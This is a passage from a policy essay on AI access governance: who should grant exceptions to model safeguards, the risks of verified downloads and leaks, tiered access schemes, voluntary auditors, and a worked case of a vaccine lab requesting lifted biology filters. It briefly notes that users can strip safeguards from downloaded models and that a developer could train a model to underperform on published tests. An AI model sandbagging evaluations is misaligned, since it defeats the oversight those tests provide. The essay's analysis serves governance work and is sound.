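Withdrawal is practical when the company keeps control of the product. Zoox has argued that because it does not sell its robotaxis, they remain in its "direct control at all times" and it can resolve safety problems quickly. When NHTSA earlier let Zoox demonstrate its vehicles, it barred the company from selling or transferring them except on terms the agency authorised. A company that hosts an AI model keeps similar control over it, but people who download a model can copy it for free, remove its safeguards and use it unobserved.

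Licence terms do little to change this. Özcan and colleagues mention, for example, allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes, which the licences prohibited. They still think open release may be appropriate for most models. For a model that is too dangerous to release openly but has clear scientific value, they propose verified downloads, in which the developer gives the files only to researchers whose credentials it has checked. Their precedents are dbGaP, an American archive of genetic data, and UK Biobank, which holds health data from half a million volunteers. Both require researchers to apply for access and protect the data.

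Verified downloads would help researchers who need to retrain a model or study its internal workings and cannot do so through the developer's interface. They also avoid giving the files to everyone at once. But the developer can no longer monitor or withdraw a copy once it is downloaded. With *s* at zero, the break-even harm in the earlier example halves to about $9.5 million, before counting leaks.

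Leaks are the greater danger, because once the files leak, screening no longer limits how many malicious users can get them. Suppose each holder has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking the files in a year, through theft or carelessness. The chance of at least one leak that year is about 0.5% with 50 holders and about 61% with 9,490. Verified downloads therefore make sense for a few dozen well-protected institutions, but not for a programme the size of OpenAI's.

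The select agent rules on transfers could partly guide stricter control of these copies. The government must authorise each transfer in advance, only a registered laboratory may receive the material, and the recipient must report any package that is more than 48 hours late. Developers could adopt the first two rules for model files. The third would not detect theft, because someone who steals a copy leaves the original in place.

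The rules also exempt a weakened strain of a germ, but apply again if anyone restores its strength. A government could similarly exempt models whose developers removed dangerous knowledge before release. Özcan and colleagues discuss methods for removing such knowledge and for making a model resist retraining, but describe these methods as early-stage. A person can also retrain a model at home, without a laboratory that an inspector could visit.

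As a compromise, they suggest a form of structured access, in which researchers experiment in a controlled environment. The developer can still monitor the research and withdraw access, but has to pay for the computers and build tools for each kind of research. Similarly, most researchers who use UK Biobank now analyse its data on its cloud platform instead of downloading it.

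## Who should have the power to grant exceptions

Whoever grants an exception decides how strictly to vet the holder, when to withdraw access and how much risk to other people is acceptable. That power could belong to the developer, a specialist regulator, a central executive office such as the White House's science office, or the legislature. Several recent proposals would give it to an independent licensing or review body.

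| Grantor | Knowledge of the system | Conflict of interest | Speed | Answers to | Sees risks across many exceptions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Best | Sells access | Days or weeks | Owners and customers | Only among its own users |
| Specialist regulator | Knows the field, often not the model | Takes blame for accidents more than for delays | Months | Courts and the legislature | Only in its own field |
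| Central executive office | Depends on other agencies | May want the model itself, or a political success | Days if it wants to | The head of government | Yes, if agencies and developers report to it |
| Independent body | Good, if developers must give it access | Depends on who pays for it | Weeks, with enough staff | Whatever its founding law provides | Yes, if it keeps one register |
| Legislature, through exclusions | Little | Lobbying | Years to pass, then immediate | Voters | No, because nobody applies |

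These weaknesses matter more as the possible harm grows. A developer that grants an exception to please a large customer does little damage if the customer wants to analyse malware, but could do a great deal if the customer wants help modifying a biological virus.

### Leaving it to the developer

A developer knows which filter blocked a request and what the model would answer without that filter. It can also act before any law exists. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic held back Mythos Preview on its own initiative and chose about 50 organisations to use it.

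The White House accord that six AI companies signed in September 2026 starts from a similar position. It states that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

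Developers don't ask for quite this much freedom. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told reporters in June that safety frameworks should develop "through democratic institutions", according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic wanted a statutory process after the government restricted its models that month.

Just Security, an American website on law and national security, welcomed Anthropic's caution over Mythos but was alarmed that the government had to rely on a company's goodwill. A company may become less cautious when a competitor releases a similar model or when it needs money. Its controls can also fail. On the day Anthropic announced the restricted release, a small group in a private online forum gained access to Mythos without permission. Having an outside body approve applications would not have prevented this, because the group did not apply for access.

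For ordinary security work, a quick decision from the developer matters more than a second opinion. Anthropic aims to decide on requests for its lowest tier within two days, and few public authorities could match that. The argument for having an outside body decide is much stronger when one mistaken approval could harm thousands of people.

### A regulator or a central office

A regulator works under a published law, and a company it refuses can usually go to court. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, contrasts this with recent American practice. The AI Act lets the EU's AI Office demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them and appoint independent experts to help. Developers can read these powers in advance, but RUSI observes that they are still reluctant to give the Office access because it can also enforce the law against them.

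Under the US executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, issued on 2 June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may then volunteer to give the government such a model up to 30 days before anyone else, and to choose the other early users with officials. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

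There is a reasonable case for keeping the tests secret, because a developer could train a model to do badly on published tests, and foreign spies could learn from them which attacks the NSA considers most dangerous. But the government could keep the questions secret and still publish which abilities count and which models have crossed the threshold.

The best argument for a central office is that it can overcome an agency's excess caution, which is why the SANDBOX Act would let the White House science office overrule a refusal. A central office can also coordinate between agencies. For example, a company that wants to deliver medicines by drone may need waivers from both an aviation regulator and a medicines regulator, each of which would rather wait for the other.

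But a central office may have interests of its own. In late April 2026 the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to add about 70 organisations to the roughly 50 that could use Mythos. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* gives two reasons. Officials feared misuse. The government was also a customer competing with the applicants for computing power, and officials thought Anthropic might not have enough to serve 120 organisations without slowing the government's own use of the model.

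In a statement quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), Anthropic replied that computing power was "not a constraint" and that it was discussing new members with the government. In early June it added about 150 organisations, more than twice the number in the plan the White House had opposed. Officials may have had good reasons for changing their minds, but the objection became public through an anonymous official, so the organisations left waiting had no formal decision to challenge.

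In *Cut Off*, Leicht suggests another conflict. Intelligence agencies keep some software flaws secret to use them for spying. A model that helps defenders repair those flaws would deprive the agencies of some of their tools, so the NSA might prefer to see what the model finds before defenders do. This is speculation about motives, but under the June order, the NSA's director decides which models the order covers.

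Ten days after that order, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* criticized the "total lack of rules" on how the government could turn off such a model. Rinehart (2026), in *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, calls the result "an ad hoc licensing regime". Under the terms he quotes, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls and Anthropic agreed to work with the government on standards and releases for its future models as well as the two in dispute. An argument about one security flaw thus gave officials some influence over models Anthropic had not yet built.

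A central office would be more useful with a narrower power. It could order a slow agency to decide by a fixed date, or lend it experts, but leave the decision to the agency. A company would then get an answer by the deadline from the people who understood the danger.

### Fixed exclusions

A legislature avoids these conflicts by deciding in public, before it knows who will benefit, so an unknown college gets the same rights as a famous university. *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, warns that central control of access could concentrate AI's benefits in a few companies and government bodies. Deciding through a legislature partly addresses this concern. The think tank instead favors repairing weak systems, supporting openness and spreading control more widely.

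That strategy suits software better than biology, because a hospital can install a patch overnight, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer. An exclusion also can't keep up with new models. Legislatures are better placed to decide who may grant dangerous exceptions, and on what terms, than to list the exceptions.

### The case for an independent body

*After Mythos*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that the decision to deploy a truly dangerous model should not rest on a developer's "unilateral judgment". It calls for independent oversight, outside assurance and "safety cases" (structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough to use).

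In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) set out a more detailed scheme for the SAFE AI Foundation in the United States. They separate how capable an AI system may be from who may use it, and propose three tiers.

| Tier | Purpose | Who gets access |
|---|---|---|
| 1: AI for Learning | Education and training | Almost anyone, anonymously; the files can be public |
| 2: AI for Exploration | Research and development | Users who register and identify themselves, with stricter checks for stronger systems |
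| 3: Full-Scale Frontier AI | The most powerful and consequential uses | Vetted organisations, through a controlled channel that records use |

A system's tier depends on its capability, how independently it can act, how dangerous its field is, and its declared purpose together with the evidence that it is safe. The system belongs in the highest tier that any of these factors indicates. A system for designing proteins might have modest general abilities and act only when prompted, but still belong in Tier 3 because biological design is a high-consequence field. Its developer could not move it to a lower tier by calling it educational.

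Within these tiers, access should be as wide as the risk allows. Toh and Jain use *X* for the breadth of access, from 0 (nobody) to 1 (anyone may download the system anonymously). The regulating body sets a maximum tolerable risk, *R*max, and permits the largest *X* at which the expected risk does not exceed *R*max. The permitted *X* rises with better safeguards and falls with greater capability.

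Toh and Jain consider three ways to assign tiers. Developers can assign them quickly, but without independent checks. Regulators have authority, but act slowly and use crude thresholds. Toh and Jain prefer the third option, an independent evaluation body such as a national AI safety institute. An international standards organisation would publish common criteria, much as the Internet Engineering Task Force publishes technical standards for the internet.

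Toh and Jain's scheme is clearer about systems than about exceptions. They don't say whether the body would classify a model alone or together with its filters. If it classified only the model that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share, both would probably be in Tier 3, and millions of ordinary users might need vetting. If it included the filters, Fable could be in a lower tier, and switching them off would move it up. The second reading is more useful because the body would then have to approve each new kind of trusted access. Toh and Jain also don't set out deadlines, a requirement to give reasons, or an appeals process for users whom the body refuses.

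National institutes are not always independent either. CAISI belongs to the department that imposed the June export controls, and both it and Britain's AISI need developers' consent to test models. An independent body would need a legal right to examine models, and income that neither a minister nor a single developer could cut off. A levy on all large developers would be safer than a fee for each approval, because the fee would reward the body for granting exceptions.

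Toh and Jain concede that restricting the strongest systems concentrates power, and that some developers will publish their models anyway. An independent body might not be able to do much about a model released abroad, but it could still stop a domestic developer from releasing a more dangerous one.

### Risks that add up

A grantor that considers each request separately can approve a total risk that it would never have accepted. Suppose each exception has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a serious accident in a year. With 50 exceptions in force, the chance of at least one accident is about 5%. With 500 it is about 39%, or 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰. (These figures are invented, and assume that the accidents are independent.)

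Accidents are often not independent. If most of the 500 holders hire the same contractor to isolate their models, one faulty setting could cause many accidents in the same week. Anthropic and OpenAI both used the contractor Irregular in this way. A developer that checked only its own tests could not have known that a competitor had the same weakness.

Two exceptions can also remove safeguards that were meant to back each other up, even if each exception would be sensible on its own. A developer might give a company an unfiltered biology model because it assumes the company's automated laboratory screens every DNA order. Meanwhile, a regulator might waive the screening rule because it assumes the model refuses dangerous requests.

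Rejected applicants cause a similar problem because they can apply to other developers. If three developers each detect 90% of malicious applicants independently, a malicious applicant who applies to all three has a 27% chance of being approved by at least one, compared with 10% at a single developer. Sharing refusals would make this harder, but one developer's mistaken refusal would then count against an honest applicant at the others. Developers should therefore share the reason for each refusal and remove the record if an appeal succeeds.

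Toh and Jain's risk limit doesn't solve this, because it applies to one system at a time. Twenty systems just below the limit could together carry almost 20 times the tolerable risk. An independent body could instead set a combined limit for all exceptions of the same dangerous kind. Once the total reached that limit, a new applicant would have to wait for another exception to expire or show that its project was more valuable.

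The estimates behind such a limit would be rough, and big companies might use up the allowance before a university applied. The body could reserve part of the allowance for public research. Even without a limit, a single confidential register of the most dangerous exceptions would let someone notice when exceptions relied on the same contractors or lacked safeguards.

### What the White House accord's auditors would check

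Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI (listed as SpaceX in later announcements) promised in the White House accord to work with independent auditors, who might seem suited to granting exceptions. The accord describes four layers of protection: companies run internal controls, an internal team checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses them, and an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports.

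The auditor's job is to assess whether "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". The four commitments, as Free Press Journal quotes them, do not mention exceptions. Under a narrow reading, a filter that a developer switched off for an approved customer would count as operating as intended, so the auditor would have nothing to report.

A broader reading is more sensible, because vetting customers and monitoring their use are controls too. An auditor could take 50 approved applications and check whether each met the published criteria and whether staff investigated the warnings that those users triggered. These checks would reveal careless administration, but not whether the criteria were strict enough. The auditor also reviews decisions after they are made, so it could not stop a bad exception before the customer used it.

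The timetable is another weakness. On 3 December the White House announced that each company would hire its auditor by the end of the month and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

The January standards could cover exceptions. If a company's standards required it to record who received a less-restricted model, which safeguards it removed and when access would end, the auditor could check those records under the accord's existing wording. But six separate auditors would still miss an applicant who moved from one developer to another unless they shared their findings.

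President Trump has also considered a ten-person board to police AI safety but did not name possible members, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). For now, a government task force oversees the pact. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and one of its vice chairs is Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's risk assessment of Anthropic after failing to agree on a contract with the company. A board with the same members would have the same conflicts of interest as any other central office.

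### Sharing the decision

For most dangerous exceptions, the best design would combine the developer's knowledge with an outside body's approval. The developer would decide alone on exceptions below a published danger threshold, and would propose any above it for the outside body to approve or refuse. OpenAI might keep control of Daybreak Blue, for example, but need outside approval for users of a model that could help build a biological weapon.

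The threshold also determines how many reviewers the body needs. If a review takes five working days and a reviewer works 220 days a year, the body would need about 23 reviewers for 1,000 requests a year and about 114 for 5,000. A threshold low enough to include every request for malware analysis would create a long queue and leave reviewers less time for the dangerous requests.

The most severe risks might justify requiring a second approval from outside the developer, perhaps from a biosafety authority. If two reviewers each miss 10% of bad requests and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 1%. But if both read the same forged documents, the second may catch almost nothing the first missed, so the second reviewer should collect separate evidence, for example by visiting the laboratory. Requiring two approvals also increases wrongful refusals. If each reviewer independently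 refuses 5% of honest applicants, nearly 10% will fail to get both approvals.

This makes appeals more important. RUSI asks what recourse people have when they are "on the wrong side of the line", and trusted access programmes offer little. A refused applicant should get a reason and a review by someone who did not make the original decision. When the full reason would help a forger, the grantor could give the applicant a general one and show the details to the reviewer.

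A public register should list how many exceptions are in force, which safeguards they remove, when they expire and what incidents have occurred. A confidential annex could hold the names, addresses and security plans. Outsiders could then see that a developer had removed biology filters for 40 laboratories, without learning which accounts to steal. Each exception should end automatically when the developer replaces the model or the project finishes, so that forgotten permissions do not accumulate.

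An application that gets no answer by the deadline should count as refused if the harm would be irreversible, since nobody can recall a recipe for a pathogen once it is released. An authority could abuse this rule by ignoring unpopular requests, so overdue applications should move to another reviewer, and the authority should publish how many deadlines it has missed. Automatic approval does much less harm when a trial's effects are easy to undo, as with software that sorts a company's own invoices.

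### One laboratory's request

Suppose a university laboratory in Copenhagen develops vaccines against bird flu. It wants a model to predict which mutations could help the virus evade an existing vaccine, but its biology filters block the question. The answer could help the laboratory update the vaccine before such a strain appears, but it could also help someone create the strain.

| Grantor | What would probably decide the case | Likely answer |
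|---|---|---|
| Developer | Whether the university is a customer with good security | Yes for an established customer; a small laboratory may be unable to apply |
| Danish biosafety regulator | The laboratory's staff and safety record | Yes, after some months |
| White House office | Whether foreigners should have the model | No, or a long wait |
| Independent body | Whether the ordinary model would do, and how many similar exceptions exist | Yes, in a monitored environment |
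| Legislature, through a research exclusion | Whether the work counts as research | Legal permission at once, but no model |

The developer and the Danish regulator might both approve the exception, but for different reasons. The developer would know how much the unfiltered model offers beyond the public one, and the regulator would know whether the laboratory locks its freezers. The best reason to require both signatures in this case is that neither could easily check what the other knew.

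The White House office would be the most likely to refuse an exception. June's export controls covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Even a laboratory in Boston would have had to exclude a Danish doctoral student. Nationality is a poor guide to whether a vaccine researcher is dangerous, and a bird flu pandemic would reach Boston too. But an American official would be blamed if a foreign laboratory misused the model.

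The research exclusion would help least, because the developer's filters would stay on. It would also treat this project the same as low-risk research, such as a study of tulip growth.

Under a combined design, the developer would first test whether the ordinary model could answer a less dangerous version of the question. If the model could not, the developer would propose an exception for this one project. The Danish regulator would visit the laboratory and sign the exception, and an independent body would check the request against its register. The filters would stay on until all three had agreed.

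The reviewers would also have to ask what the laboratory planned to publish. A scientist normally wants to publish the mutations in a journal, where anyone could read them. After that, vetting 12 researchers and recording every prompt would no longer protect anyone. The exception should therefore include an agreement, made before the work starts, on which results the laboratory may publish and which it may share only with vaccine makers.
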